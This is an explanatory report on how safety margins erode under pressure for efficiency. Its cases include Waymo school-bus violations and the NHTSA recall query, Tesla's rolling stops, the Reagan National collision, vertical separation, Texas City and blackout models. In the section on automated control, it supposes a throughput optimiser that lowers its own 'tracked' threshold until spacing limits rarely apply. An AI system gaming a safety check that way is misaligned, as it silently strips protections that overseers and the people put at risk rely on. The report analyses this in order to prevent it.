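On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query, RQ26006, to assess whether a recall of 2,895 Waymo vehicles had fixed the defect. Engadget's *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs* quotes the query's statement that "a majority of incidents occurred after the ... remedy date". NHTSA will also examine what caused those later incidents. It has not found that the fix failed.

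Although most of the incidents came after the fix, the weekly rate could have risen or fallen, because the later period was much longer. The faulty release was in wide use for about nine weeks before Waymo finished installing the fix. Nearly a year passed between then and the query, including about 36 school weeks. If the incidents had split evenly between the two periods, the rate per school week would have fallen by three-quarters. NHTSA has the figures to calculate the actual change, but it marked the total as confidential, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026), an account of the filing by a small news site. Outsiders also can't tell how many of the later incidents came from software and how many from wrong answers by remote assistants.

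Waymo replied that it had made "significant improvements" and had received no citations since March 2026, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026). Citations depend on a camera or police officer catching the car, so their absence is encouraging but does not prove that the violations stopped.

Later in November, Waymo was more willing to withdraw its cars from a risky setting. California barred them from its freeways after several had entered active construction zones, and Waymo then suspended freeway driving nationwide while it worked on a fix, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*.

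### How Waymo compares with human drivers

Waymo has consistently argued that its cars are safer than human drivers. KSAT's *Waymo recalls certain models after reports of vehicles not stopping* (2025) reports that its chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, said in December 2025 that the November update had made the cars better than human drivers around school buses. Republic World's *US Safety Board Opens Probe Into Waymo Robotaxis Passing Stopped School Buses* (2026) reports that the company said in January that its cars handled thousands of school bus encounters a week without trouble.

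That could be true. The five other vehicles on East Oltorf Street show how low the human standard can be. Checking the claim would require the number of violations per encounter for both kinds of driver, which neither statement gives.

The absence of collisions is weaker evidence of safety than it sounds. Austin had counted 24 violations by mid-January and Atlanta six, for a total of 30. Thirty passes without a collision can rule out a collision risk above about one in ten per pass, but not a risk of one in a hundred, which would be intolerable around schoolchildren and would usually produce no collision in 30 passes.

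Waymo has much more data on crashes in general. It reports 91 per cent fewer crashes with serious injuries than human drivers in the same cities, and 92 per cent fewer that injure pedestrians. NPR's *Waymo will recall software after its self-driving cars passed stopped school buses* (2025) notes that analyses by Ars Technica, a technology news site, and the newsletter Understanding AI support the claim that the cars are safer. Zipper's *We Still Don't Know if Robotaxis Are Safer Than Human Drivers* (2026) argues that the question remains open. It almost certainly does for deaths, because at the human rate given earlier, the 100 million miles that Waymo had driven by July 2025 would include only about three fatal crashes.

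Even if the crash figures are right, they don't show whether the cars are safe around school buses. An average over 100 million miles can improve while one rare situation gets more dangerous, and the cars meet a loading school bus on only a tiny fraction of those miles. The figures do make it unlikely that Waymo's cars follow rewards like those Knox and colleagues surveyed, under which crashes every few kilometres would be acceptable.

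### Whether a progress target was to blame

None of the sources found shows that a progress target caused the school bus violations. Drivers were noticing bolder Waymos in September 2025, the month the faulty release went into wide use, but that timing is suggestive at most. The recall report mentions no target for speed, trip time or number of rides. It does describe a feature for keeping traffic moving, in line with Ludwick's concern about passive cars, but a designer could want such a feature for reasons other than throughput.

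NHTSA has asked for much of the evidence that could settle this. Its letter to Waymo of 3 December 2025, NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), requested

- the reason for every relevant design change since March 2020
- the metrics Waymo uses to judge its cars' safety, reliability and predictions
- an explanation of the software's decision in each incident
- the criteria by which the software or a remote assistant decides that a car may go.

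Whether the pursuit of progress contributed to the fault depends mainly on why Waymo made the August release. It did contribute if Waymo adopted the new prediction method because it shortened trips or reduced the time cars spent standing still, and accepted more violations or failed to check for them. If Waymo was trying to predict other drivers more accurately and overlooked the effect on school buses, the fault was an ordinary software error.

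Waymo could also test the question directly by replaying the recorded incidents in simulation with less weight on progress, if its software has such a weight, and nothing else changed. If the cars then stayed behind the bus, that would suggest progress was a cause, whereas driving off again would suggest a problem with the prediction method or the rule about priority vehicles. For the January incident, Waymo could check whether it sets its remote assistants a target for answering quickly and whether they give more wrong answers when they hurry.

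### Tesla's rolling stops

Tesla designed its rolling stops deliberately. From October 2020, test versions of its Full Self-Driving software, which a human driver has to supervise, could drive through an all-way stop without stopping. According to Tesla's 2022 recall report to NHTSA, the car could do this only if the driver had switched the function on and the car was travelling at no more than 5.6 mph. Every road into the junction also had to have a speed limit of 30 mph or less, visibility had to be good, and the software had to detect no moving cars, pedestrians or cyclists nearby.

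This is a clear example of a relaxed limit, because the law requires a full stop at a stop sign and Tesla's engineers raised the limit to 5.6 mph. A car that brakes and accelerates at 2 m/s² loses only about 1.25 seconds by slowing from 5.6 mph to a halt and returning to that speed, plus however long it pauses. Saving time may not have been the main purpose, since many people drive this way and a full stop can surprise the driver behind. Tesla later offered the behaviour as part of a driving profile called "Assertive", which also followed other cars more closely and changed lanes more often.

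The conditions show that the engineers had considered the risk and judged it acceptable when the junction looked empty. That judgement depended on the car detecting everyone nearby, and a full stop is partly meant to give a driver time to notice someone they missed at first glance. Tesla knew of no crashes or injuries from the function. After meeting NHTSA in January 2022, it recalled 53,822 vehicles and switched the function off with a software update.

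## How safety limits get relaxed in air traffic

Tesla's engineers relaxed the rule on stop signs in a single step. More often, people relax safety limits gradually, because they take each uneventful period as evidence that relaxing them further will be safe.

*Drift into Failure*, a 2011 book by the safety researcher Sidney Dekker, gives an example from airline maintenance. One airliner's manufacturer originally recommended 300 to 350 flight hours between greasings of the screw that tilts the tailplane. Alaska Airlines lengthened the interval in several steps, which regulators accepted, and by 1996 it was about 2,550 hours. In January 2000 the worn threads around the screw gave way on Flight 261, and all 88 people on board died. Each extension had looked modest because people compared it with the previous interval and rarely with the original.

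Suppose a margin starts out so wide that an accident would happen once in 1,000 years. Managers trim the margin after every year without an accident, and each trim doubles the risk. By the ninth year the risk is about one accident every four years, yet the managers have a 60 per cent chance of getting through all nine years without one. Nine years without an accident would be weak evidence of safety, because they rule out, with 95 per cent confidence, only rates above about one accident every three years.

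### Pressure towards a boundary that nobody sees

Rasmussen (1997), in *Risk management in a dynamic society*, explains where the pressure to relax safety limits comes from. He describes work as moving within a space bounded by bankruptcy, overload and accidents. Managers move work away from bankruptcy by demanding efficiency, while staff move it away from overload by looking for easier ways to do the job. Both movements lead towards the accident boundary.

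Safety limits can loosen without anyone intending it. As conditions vary from day to day, people try slightly different ways of working and keep the ones that save money or effort. Written rules don't prevent this because, in Rasmussen's view, people practically never follow them to the letter. Following them exactly, known as working to rule, is how civil servants disrupt an office without going on strike.

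The accident boundary is also hard to see. Hazardous systems have several layers of protection, so one layer can fail unnoticed while the others still prevent an accident. How close one person is to the boundary then depends on what others have done to the remaining layers. Rasmussen gives the example of the ferry that capsized off Zeebrugge in 1987. The people responsible for its design, cargo, timetable and crew were each trying to be cost-effective, and none of them could see how their decisions combined.

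Safety campaigns counter the pressure to relax limits only while they last. Widening the margin may not help for long either, because people adapt to it. Rasmussen recommends finding the boundary of safe operation and making it visible to those who work near it. He suggests that working close to a known boundary may be safer than demanding a large margin that will erode unpredictably.

David Woods and other safety researchers describe a "law of stretched systems", under which an organisation soon turns spare capacity into more output. If a new tool lets a controller handle 30 landings an hour as comfortably as 25, managers schedule 30. The controller is then as busy as before, with less time to correct a mistake.

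In Rasmussen's model, behaviour can move while the official limit stays the same. The sociologist Diane Vaughan showed how official judgements of acceptable risk can move too. Her 1996 book, *The Challenger Launch Decision*, follows the damage found in the rubber seals of the space shuttle's booster rockets from 1981 onwards. The design allowed for no damage, but the shuttles kept returning safely, and engineers came to classify some damage, and later more, as an acceptable risk. On a cold morning in January 1986, a seal failed and seven astronauts died. Vaughan found that people had largely followed NASA's own procedures, and she called the process the normalisation of deviance.

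### The hindsight objection

These accounts start from an accident and work backwards. Large organisations constantly adjust their procedures, and most adjustments don't lead to accidents. Someone who knows that an accident happened can pick out the few adjustments that point towards it and call them drift. Longer greasing intervals are sometimes good management, and people might have seen this one that way if Flight 261 had landed safely.

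Rasmussen makes a similar complaint about investigators who blame human error. Since nobody follows the rules to the letter, they can always find someone who broke one. But his own account is open to the same objection. He argues that if the immediate cause of an accident had been absent, another would very likely have triggered it later, and nobody can check that for a single accident.

If records made before the accident show that people had already measured a shrinking margin or warned about it, the problem is not a product of hindsight. But such warnings may be common and seldom followed by disaster. To find out, researchers would need the same records from places that had no accident.

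### The collision near Reagan National Airport

On the evening of 29 January 2025, a regional jet landing at Reagan National Airport in Washington collided with an Army helicopter over the Potomac River. All 67 people on the two aircraft died.

NTSB's official investigation report, *Midair Collision over the Potomac River* (2026), lists the failures of the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) first in its statement of probable cause. The FAA had placed a helicopter route close to a runway approach, failed to review it regularly and failed to act on recommendations about the collision risk. The statement also cites the air traffic system's overreliance on visual separation "in order to promote efficient traffic flow". Other causes include the helicopter crew's failure to keep clear of the jet, the workload in the tower, and altimeter errors that the Army had not made its pilots aware of.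 NTSB lists an "unsustainable airport arrival rate" as a contributing factor.

In good weather, with aircraft landing northbound on the main runway, the arrival rate was 36 an hour. When traffic was heavy, controllers wanted arrivals 4 nautical miles apart, to leave room for a departure in each gap. The two targets were hard to meet together, because 36 arrivals at that spacing make a line 144 nautical miles long. If they all used the main runway, they would have to average 144 knots over the ground. Many airliners fly the last few miles at 130 to 140 knots, and a headwind slows them further. At 30 arrivals an hour, the rate the FAA adopted after the accident, 120 knots is enough for the same spacing.

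In practice, controllers often did not maintain the 4-mile spacing. An FAA review found that about 40 per cent of arrivals were less than 4 miles apart by the time they reached the runway. On the night of the accident, spacing fell below 4 miles nine times among the last 16 arrivals.

Controllers made up for the lack of space between arrivals by asking some pilots to switch to a shorter runway, Runway 33, whose approach crosses the river. Slowing aircraft down would also have worked, but it would have delayed the traffic behind them. That night the crew ahead of Flight 5342 declined the switch, but Flight 5342's crew accepted it. Their new path crossed Route 4, which helicopters followed along the river's east bank at up to 200 feet. A helicopter at that height over the bank would pass about 75 feet below a jet on the normal glide path.

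The standard separation was 500 feet vertically or 1.5 miles horizontally. Under visual separation, however, a pilot who reports the other aircraft in sight becomes responsible for avoiding it, and no minimum distance applies. A former manager estimated that the tower relied on helicopter pilots to do this "99% of the time". Without visual separation, controllers would have had to hold helicopters or send airliners around for another approach.

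Over the years, pilots and controllers even stopped insisting that a crew see the traffic before using visual separation. One experienced Army instructor told investigators that he had sometimes asked for visual separation before he could see the traffic, because he might otherwise have to wait. The NTSB thinks the instructor on the accident flight had probably picked up the same habit. In November 2024, auditors heard controllers tell airline crews that a helicopter had them in sight before the helicopter's crew had reported seeing them. The NTSB describes this as a "drift in operating practices" and cites Vaughan and Rasmussen.

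The tower also relaxed its logging rules. Its procedures called for a separate helicopter controller until 9:30 on weekday evenings, although a supervisor could combine that job with the main controller's. In June 2023 the tower stopped requiring a log entry each time this happened, and a year later it stopped requiring the reason to be logged. On the day of the accident, the two jobs were separate for only about 80 minutes.

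### The warnings on record

In May 2023, the facility that hands arrivals over to the tower asked to lower the arrival rate from 36 an hour to 32 in the same conditions. One reason was that airlines had replaced small aircraft with larger ones that often could not use the short runways, which put more traffic on the main one. The NTSB found that the FAA broke its own review process by denying the request without feedback. A manager said the request failed because it was "too political", but the NTSB attributes that account to a tower manager in one passage and to a manager at the other facility in another.

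Between January 2018 and February 2025, radar recorded aeroplanes and helicopters on the two river routes coming within 1,000 feet of each other 4,067 times and within 500 feet 348 times. The NTSB gives a rate of 5.6 a month for the closer encounters, but 348 encounters at that rate would span about 62 months, not the 86 between those dates. Some of the encounters were probably routine passes in which the pilots could see each other well.

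The figures available before the accident showed nearly 350 such encounters without a collision. That record could rule out, with 95 per cent confidence, only a collision risk above about 1 in 115 per encounter. At 5.6 encounters a month, a risk of 1 in 115 would mean a collision about every 20 months.

The FAA had not used those data to track how close aircraft came to each other. Another of its systems automatically flagged 874 events around the airport between June 2022 and May 2025, and its reviewers classified none of them as a near midair collision. The reviewers looked mainly at whether anyone had broken a rule. Visual separation had no minimum distance, so they could find no violation however close the aircraft came.

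These records weaken the hindsight objection because they show that staff asked for a lower arrival rate 20 months before the accident. There is much less evidence from other airports. The FAA's review noted that San Diego, Long Beach and Palm Beach, which have similar runways, accepted between 24 and 28 arrivals an hour. But the FAA has no standard definition of a close encounter, so nobody yet knows whether other airports have as many and have been luckier.

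Drift also doesn't explain everything that went wrong. The FAA told investigators that it had never designed its helicopter routes to separate helicopters from aeroplanes, but three Army pilots had assumed that staying below the published heights would keep them clear. The FAA could not produce records of the annual reviews that might have exposed the misunderstanding. On that evidence, the 75-foot gap was a hazard in the route's design that didn't require any gradual relaxation of limits.

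It is also uncertain whether a lower arrival rate would have prevented the collision. The controller believed traffic was easing at the time, and his supervisor rated the volume at 3 out of 5. But with more room between arrivals, the controller would have had less reason to ask Flight 5342 to change runways.

### What carries over to automated control

People controlled the traffic at Reagan National, and some of their habits have no equivalent in software. A program that requires aircraft to stay 500 feet or 1.5 miles apart will still require it after years without an accident, and it won't save time by reporting that it sees an aircraft before it does. Under such a program, helicopters would wait and some airliners would have to go around. Managers could measure the delay every day, and whoever had the authority to change the 500-foot limit would face pressure to reduce it.

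The pressure for efficiency applies fully to automated systems. People weigh it against other concerns and respond unevenly, whereas an optimiser scored on landings per hour follows it consistently. Automation can also reproduce the mistake of treating a quiet period as evidence that smaller margins are safe, if engineers let a system reduce its own margins whenever nothing has gone wrong.

The software equivalent of visual separation is any condition that switches off a numerical limit. Suppose a spacing tool may ignore the minimum distance whenever its sensors classify the other aircraft as "tracked". If the optimiser that sets the spacing can also adjust the threshold for that classification, it can raise throughput by lowering the threshold until nearly every aircraft counts as tracked. The sighting rule at Reagan National weakened in much the same way.

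The staff who asked for fewer arrivals in 2023 could see that the target itself was the problem. Nothing in a throughput optimiser's objective would lead it to make that request. Replacing the staff with software would remove some bad habits, but also people who might object.

Automation might also have eased the pressure. Software for delivering arrivals at steadier intervals had been at the approach facility for at least ten years, and controllers had trained on it, but the FAA had not switched it on, citing budget constraints and other priorities. Partial use began in October 2025. The law of stretched systems predicts that a smoother flow will soon bring calls for more arrivals, so the safety benefit depends partly on whether the FAA holds down the arrival rate.

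### Halving the vertical separation

Air traffic authorities have also reduced margins deliberately. Until the late 1990s, aircraft cruising above 29,000 feet generally had to stay 2,000 feet apart vertically, twice the separation required lower down. Altimeters calculate height from air pressure. At 35,000 feet the air is about a third as dense as at sea level, so the same pressure error produces a height error about three times as large.

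In the 1980s, several countries used precise radar to measure how far aircraft strayed from their assigned heights. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the United Nations agency that sets standards for air traffic, concluded that 1,000 feet of vertical separation would be enough if aircraft met a stricter altimeter standard. The 1,000-foot minimum took effect over the North Atlantic starting in 1997, and reached Europe in 2002 and the United States in 2005. It added six cruising levels between 29,000 and 41,000 feet.

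ICAO set a target level of safety, the highest collision risk it would accept. For errors in holding height, the target is 2.5 fatal accidents per billion flight hours. Nobody could check that by counting collisions, since it would take 1.2 billion hours without one to show that the target had been met. ICAO instead used a collision-risk model that grew out of work by the British researcher Peter Reich in the 1960s. In simplified form, it multiplies three quantities that researchers can estimate separately:

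risk = (passings per flight hour) × (chance of lateral overlap) × (chance of vertical overlap)

A passing occurs when two aircraft on the same route, at neighbouring levels, go over and under each other. Lateral overlap means that they are close enough sideways to hit, and vertical overlap means that height errors have used up the whole 1,000 feet. ICAO's specification assumes 2.5 passings an hour between aircraft flying in opposite directions and a lateral chance of 0.058. The vertical chance must then be no more than 1.7 in 100 million:

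2.5 × 0.058 × 0.000000017 = 2.5 per billion flight hours

To keep the chance of vertical overlap low, the standard limits the average altimeter error for each type of aircraft to 80 feet, and the average plus three standard deviations to 245 feet. Even if two aircraft assigned altitudes 1,000 feet apart were each 245 feet off toward each other, they would still pass 510 feet apart.

Pilots can't see an altimeter error, and neither can controllers, because the aircraft's transponder transmits the same wrong height. Ground stations and portable GPS units therefore measure the true height. Airlines generally have to submit at least two aircraft of each type for checks every two years. The Army had no comparable programme for its helicopters near major airports. According to the NTSB's *Systemic Failures Led to Midair Collision Over Potomac River in Washington* (2026), the Army's safety staff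 did not recognise that crews were routinely flying above the permitted heights.

The model's assumptions can go out of date, sometimes because equipment improves. The lateral figure assumes that aircraft wander from the centre of their route with a standard deviation of 0.3 nautical miles, but satellite navigation keeps them much closer to it. If the standard deviation fell to 0.05 miles, the chance of lateral overlap would rise to about 0.35 and the calculated risk to six times the target. Over the oceans, pilots now deliberately fly up to 2 miles to the right of their route, which restores some of the scatter.

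The height checks also miss an aircraft that accurately holds the wrong level. In 2006 an airliner and a business jet collided over the Amazon, killing 154 people. Both were at 37,000 feet, so a separation of 2,000 feet between levels would not have helped. ICAO's broader target of 5 fatal accidents per billion flight hours includes such mistakes. Monitoring groups for the North Atlantic have repeatedly estimated that the vertical collision risk exceeds this target, mainly because of aircraft at the wrong level. Authorities responded by improving procedures and communications, but kept the 1,000-foot separation. That was reasonable if wider separation would have prevented few of those errors, but it shows that authorities do not automatically restore a margin when a target is missed.

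### Time-based spacing at Heathrow

In 2015, Heathrow deliberately reduced the distance between landing aircraft. The rules set a minimum distance to keep each aircraft out of the wake of the one ahead. In a strong headwind, aircraft take longer to cover that distance, so fewer can land each hour.

If two aircraft approach 4 nautical miles apart at an airspeed of 160 knots, the second is 93 seconds behind the first in a 5-knot headwind, and a steady stream at that spacing would land 39 aircraft an hour. In a 40-knot headwind, the interval grows to 120 seconds and the rate drops to 30. With time-based spacing, controllers keep the interval at 93 seconds, which shortens the distance to 3.1 nautical miles in the stronger wind.

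Aircraft can fly closer together in a strong wind without reducing the safety margin, because the wind makes each wake decay or drift away sooner. NATS, which runs Britain's air traffic control, and its European partners checked this by measuring the wakes of more than 150,000 aircraft with lasers. The software works out the gap for each pair of aircraft and marks it on the controller's screen. The separate minimum distance for radar control still applies.

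NATS reported nearly one extra landing an hour on average and about three in strong headwinds, and said delays from headwinds fell by roughly 60 per cent. It also reported no increase in wake encounters. That result is encouraging, but it comes from the system's operator, and serious encounters are rare enough that a moderate rise could be hard to detect.

A planning condition also protected Heathrow from the law of stretched systems. It caps Heathrow at 480,000 flights a year, so the recovered capacity could not be filled with new flights. The airport used most of the gain to keep to its existing schedule on windy days.

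### Telling a justified reduction from drift

A large reduction in a safety margin isn't necessarily drift. ICAO cut its margin in half without drifting. Official approval doesn't rule out drift either, since regulators accepted Alaska Airlines' greasing intervals and visual separation was within the rules.

The cases differ mainly in the evidence people had before they reduced the margin. ICAO and NATS each measured what the margin was there to absorb. For Alaska Airlines, that would have meant measuring the wear on the screw and extending the interval only if the wear stayed low. The airline did check for wear periodically, but it lengthened the time between those checks as well.

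At Reagan National, the equivalent would have been to find out how reliably pilots see the traffic they are supposed to avoid. Research cited by the NTSB suggests that they often see it late. When two aircraft are closing at 120 knots in daylight, the chance that a pilot has spotted the other aircraft reaches 85 per cent only 12 seconds before they would collide. The helicopter crew had to look for traffic at night, against city lights, through goggles that narrowed their view.

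Measurements also have to continue after a margin is reduced, and someone has to decide in advance which result would require restoring it. An authority could have set a maximum number of encounters within 500 feet and cut the arrival rate or closed the helicopter route whenever the count exceeded it. The North Atlantic figures suggest that even a published target needs someone with the power to enforce it. Statistical alarms can help distinguish a real rise in the count from random variation.

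The work on vertical separation took more than a decade to change one number. An adaptive controller may change its settings every few minutes, too often for anyone to study each change that way. An authority could instead approve a range of settings in advance and keep measuring height errors, wakes or close encounters while the controller operates within that range.

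## Process plants and power grids run close to their limits

Engineers at oil refineries and chemical plants set limits on temperature, pressure and liquid level, and software adjusts the plant's settings within those limits to maximise profit.

### How a plant optimiser chooses its settings

A typical plant has two layers of control. The slow layer uses a model of the plant and current prices to choose set-points, often every few hours. The fast layer adjusts valves and heaters from second to second to hold the plant at those set-points.

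*ECCBO* (2024) describes a slow optimising layer that learns from measurements. Engineers first pair each limit with something the plant can adjust, such as a valve, and tune a fast controller to hold it. The optimiser then waits for the plant to settle, measures the running cost, updates a statistical model of that cost and picks the next set-points. The fast controllers keep working throughout, so badly chosen set-points should raise the running cost without breaking a limit.

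As with the time gap between cars, the best setting often lies on a limit. In a process simulated in *ARRTOC* (2023), the optimiser sets the product composition, liquid level and pressure, and the best values lie exactly where three limits meet. A small disturbance in the wrong direction would break at least one limit.

Engineers therefore keep a margin, called the back-off, between the set-point and each limit. *Artificial-reference tracking MPC with probabilistically validated performance on industrial embedded systems* (2025) explains that this is needed because the model never matches the plant exactly, outside disturbances occur, and the controller has to estimate part of the plant's state. A larger back-off makes violations less likely but reduces output.

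Suppose a reactor makes more product when it runs hotter, but must stay below 350 °C. Its temperature fluctuates around the set-point in a bell curve with a standard deviation of 2 °C. If engineers accept a 1 per cent chance of exceeding the limit, the set-point can be

350 − 2.33 × 2 = 345.3 °C

If a better controller halves the fluctuation to 1 °C, the same rule allows 347.7 °C. The plant turns the improvement into output.

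| | Fluctuation of 2 °C | Fluctuation of 1 °C |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Set-point | 345.3 °C | 347.7 °C |
| Time above 350 °C in normal running | 1% | 1% |
| Average overshoot when above 350 °C | 0.7 °C | 0.3 °C |
| Time above 350 °C if the thermometer reads 3 °C low | 20% | 75% |

In normal running the new arrangement is slightly safer, because the overshoots are smaller. But a thermometer that reads 3 °C low makes the controller hold the reactor 3 °C too hot, and the allowance didn't cover that fault. With the better controller and the old set-point, the same fault would put the reactor over the limit only 5 per cent of the time. This is another case of the law of stretched systems, here built into a formula. The higher set-point does no harm if the 350 °C limit is well below the temperature at which anything breaks.

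An optimiser can also shrink its allowance for measurement noise as it collects data. In simulations in *Sufficient Conditions for Feasibility and Optimality of Real-Time Optimization Schemes* (2013), the allowance starts at three standard deviations and falls with the square root of the number of readings, so 100 readings cut it to a tenth. In a noisy test that ran for 500 steps, the final settings still broke the limit slightly. A higher confidence level would have made that less likely but reduced performance somewhat.

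### The Texas City explosion

On 23 March 2005, operators at BP's refinery in Texas City, Texas, were restarting a distillation tower after a month of maintenance. They pumped flammable liquid into the 170-foot tower for more than three hours without letting any out. The tower overflowed, liquid spurted from a vent stack, and the vapour exploded, killing 15 people and injuring 180. The U.S. Chemical Safety and Hazard Investigation Board (CSB) gives the official account in *Refinery Explosion and Fire* (2007).

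The written procedure called for filling the tower until its level gauge read 50 per cent, which meant about 6.5 feet of liquid. The gauge covered only a five-foot span near the bottom, so above about 9 feet nobody could tell how much liquid the tower held. CSB examined the computer records of 19 start-ups over five years, including the fatal one:

- In 15 of them, the liquid rose above the range of the gauge, and in eight it stayed there for more than an hour.
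- The level passed the high alarm setting 65 times, and the tower spent more than 50 hours above it.
- Only one start-up kept the level within the gauge's range and the pressure within its alarm limits.

The operators overfilled because the level swung up and down during start-ups, and if it fell too low, the loss of flow could damage a furnace. They did not know that too much liquid was also dangerous. Managers could have looked at the same records, but none of the 18 earlier start-ups led to an investigation of the high levels.

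Texas City was mainly a case of behaviour that no limit covered, because BP had set no upper safe operating limit for the level in this tower. The earlier start-ups broke a procedure and passed an alarm setting, but BP's program for recording when equipment ran outside its limits had no upper level to check them against. Nobody had switched on the program's reports to managers either.

On the day of the explosion, one high-level alarm went off at 3:09 a.m. and stayed on, but operators expected it to sound during a start-up. A second, independent alarm never sounded. The sight glass, a window for checking the level by eye, was too dirty to read. The gauge was wrongly calibrated and showed 7.9 feet and falling when the liquid had reached 158 feet. Supervisors knew the gauge needed repair but had put the work off because the maintenance schedule left too little time. The alarm on the drum that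 caught the overflow also failed, and CSB believes a working one might have led some people to leave the area.

Little of this was the fault of automatic control. An automatic valve regulated the flow into the tower, and another could have regulated the flow out, but the operator had closed that one by hand. Before the overflow, the faulty gauge never read below 78 per cent, so a controller set to 50 per cent would probably have opened the outlet valve and drained the tower despite the error. But the control system made the mistake harder to notice by showing the flows in and out on separate screens. The tower also had no independent shutdown to stop the feed when the level got too high.

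The CSB concluded that "cost-cutting, failure to invest and production pressures" from BP's executives had weakened safety at the refinery. Total maintenance spending had fallen by 41 per cent during the 1990s. In 1999 BP told its refineries to cut fixed costs by another 25 per cent, and Texas City nearly did. The head of another BP refinery considered the cut unsafe and refused to make it in full. Texas City's central training staff shrank from 28 people to 8. In a 2004 strategy document, the refinery's managers wrote that staff would have to "operate within the shrinking margin for error". During the start-up, one operator was running the controls for three units after working 12-hour shifts for 29 consecutive days.

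BP executives also took the refinery's very low personal injury rate as a sign that the plant was safe. But that rate mostly counts common accidents such as falls, which have little to do with whether a tower will overflow.

There is strong evidence that cost pressure contributed to the problems with staffing, training and repairs, because BP's own audits had described them before the explosion. The evidence that it led to the habit of overfilling is weaker. Overfilling protected a furnace and avoided delays, and the CSB cites no production target that required it. An independent panel later found significant safety problems at all five of BP's American refineries, so such conditions don't always lead to an explosion.

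By March 2025 the recipients had acted on 25 of CSB's 26 recommendations, according to CSB's *The 20th Anniversary of the 2005 Fatal BP America Refinery Explosion*. In the remaining one, CSB asks the federal workplace safety regulator to require a safety review before a company cuts budgets or staff in ways that could affect dangerous processes. Federal rules already required such a review for equipment changes, such as a new valve, but still not for the loss of staff who monitor the equipment.

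### A model of blackouts

A power grid can move towards its limits over decades. Each transmission line can carry a limited amount of power, and when one fails, its power shifts to the others. If that overloads them, they may fail too, and the failures can spread across a continent. In August 2003, such a cascade cut off power to about 55 million people in north-eastern America.

The physicist Benjamin Carreras, the engineer Ian Dobson and their colleagues Vickie Lynch and David Newman built a model of how grids get into this position. Carreras, Lynch and colleagues (2004), in *Complex dynamics of blackouts in power transmission systems*, combine growing demand with the repairs and upgrades that engineers make. Carreras, Tchawou Tchuisseu and colleagues (2020), in *Effects of demand control on the complex dynamics of electric power system blackouts*, describe the basic version, which repeats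 these steps for each simulated day:

1. Demand grows slightly, at a rate of 2 per cent a year, and also varies at random from day to day.
2. If spare generating capacity has fallen to 20 per cent of demand, the model adds more.
3. Each line has a tiny chance of failing by itself. The model then works out how to send power over the lines that remain.
4. An overloaded line may also fail, in which case the model sends the power another way and checks again. It repeats this until no more lines fail. If some demand is still unmet, the result is a blackout.
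5. The next day, engineers repair every line that failed or was overloaded in the blackout and increase its capacity, in this version by 7 per cent.

The last step creates a feedback loop. When lines are nearly full, blackouts are common, and the resulting upgrades create spare capacity. Blackouts then become rare, so engineers upgrade little and demand catches up. If the power on a line grows as fast as demand, it uses up a 7 per cent upgrade in about three and a half years.

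Power grids settle at a dangerous level of loading. *Examining Criticality of Blackouts in Power System Models with Cascading Events* (2002) looked for a critical loading in three models, the point where the average size of a blackout rises sharply as the grid carries more power. Below it, most failures stay local. Near it, a single failure can occasionally take down much of the network. Physicists use the term self-organised criticality for a system that moves to such a point without anyone steering it there. Dobson, Carreras and colleagues apply the idea to grids in *Complex systems analysis of series of blackouts* (2007). The usual comparison is a sandpile, which steepens with each added grain until a slide flattens it again.

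### How well the blackout records fit

The main evidence is that very large blackouts happen more often than a bell curve or similar distribution would predict. In North American records, the sizes of large blackouts roughly follow a power law, in which each doubling in size makes blackouts rarer by the same factor. Carreras and colleagues found an exponent of 1.88 in their simulated grid, which they describe as relatively similar to the North American data. With that exponent, blackouts at least twice as large are 3.7 times rarer, and those at least ten times as large are 76 times rarer. Under a distribution with a thinner tail, blackouts at least ten times as large could be thousands of times rarer.

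A power law doesn't identify its cause, though. Carreras, Dobson and colleagues (2002), in *Critical points and transitions in an electric power transmission model*, found that running near a critical point can produce power laws like those in the records. But in 1999 Jean Carlson and John Doyle showed that power laws also appear when designers use limited resources to protect against the failures they expect, without the system settling at a critical point. The 2020 work calls self-organised criticality only "one possible principle".

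The records are also short. In 2009, Aaron Clauset, Cosma Shalizi and Mark Newman tested data on 211 American blackouts and found that a power law fitted well, but they couldn't rule out some other distributions. The largest blackouts are the most useful for telling these distributions apart, and there have been few of them.

In the model, engineers strengthen a line only after a blackout, whereas real power companies also forecast demand and add capacity in advance. This planning could keep a grid away from the critical point, unless the companies relied on the new capacity when they accepted more load.

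The model also has no throughput target. It reaches the critical point through growing demand alone. In *Blackouts Ahead on Our Unruly Power Grids* (2013), the journalist Peter Fairley reports the idea that pressure to cut costs also leads operators to accept higher loads. That would speed up the same process, since carrying more power on existing lines is cheaper than building new ones, but the model cannot show how much cost pressure contributes.

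In the 2020 simulation, sudden bursts of demand made blackouts more frequent but lowered the average load on the lines, because each blackout brought upgrades. Appliances that postponed moderate bursts until demand was lower brought the number of blackouts back to about its original level. Preventing small blackouts also prevented the upgrades that would have followed, but it didn't make the largest blackouts more likely. Some improvements in control can evidently last, at least in the model, if they move load to times when the grid has spare capacity.

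### Learning controllers in real plants

Learning controllers now run some industrial equipment, and data-centre cooling is the best-known example. Fans, pumps and chillers use electricity to remove heat from the servers. Cooling the servers less saves energy but brings them closer to their temperature limit, just as reducing delay at a junction narrows its safety margin.

Google reported in 2016 that recommendations from a neural network had cut its cooling energy by 40 per cent. *Digital Twin-Based Cooling System Optimization for Data Center* (2026) notes that the claim drew criticism because nobody had peer-reviewed or reproduced it. In 2018 Google said that software now controlled the cooling directly and saved about 30 per cent on average. Before sending an action to the data centre, the software checked it against a list of limits that operators had written, and the local control system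 then checked it again. The operators also kept the software to a narrower range of settings than the equipment allowed, and accepted smaller savings as a result.

It is unclear whether Google's controller used reinforcement learning. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) does not count it without a public primary source, since it may have used a predictive model instead. The survey does count two live trials in commercial buildings, run with the equipment company Trane. In these trials, the controller chose 12 set-points and switched equipment on and off. Luo and colleagues (2022) reported energy savings of about 9 and 13 per cent.

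The Trane controller worked under two kinds of limits. Some applied to its own actions, such as the lowest water temperature it could request, and the software could guarantee these by removing forbidden choices. Others applied to later sensor readings, such as the temperature the water actually reached. The controller could only predict those readings, so the limits on them need an allowance like the one for the reactor. Without it, running close to these limits to make savings can breach them when a prediction is wrong.

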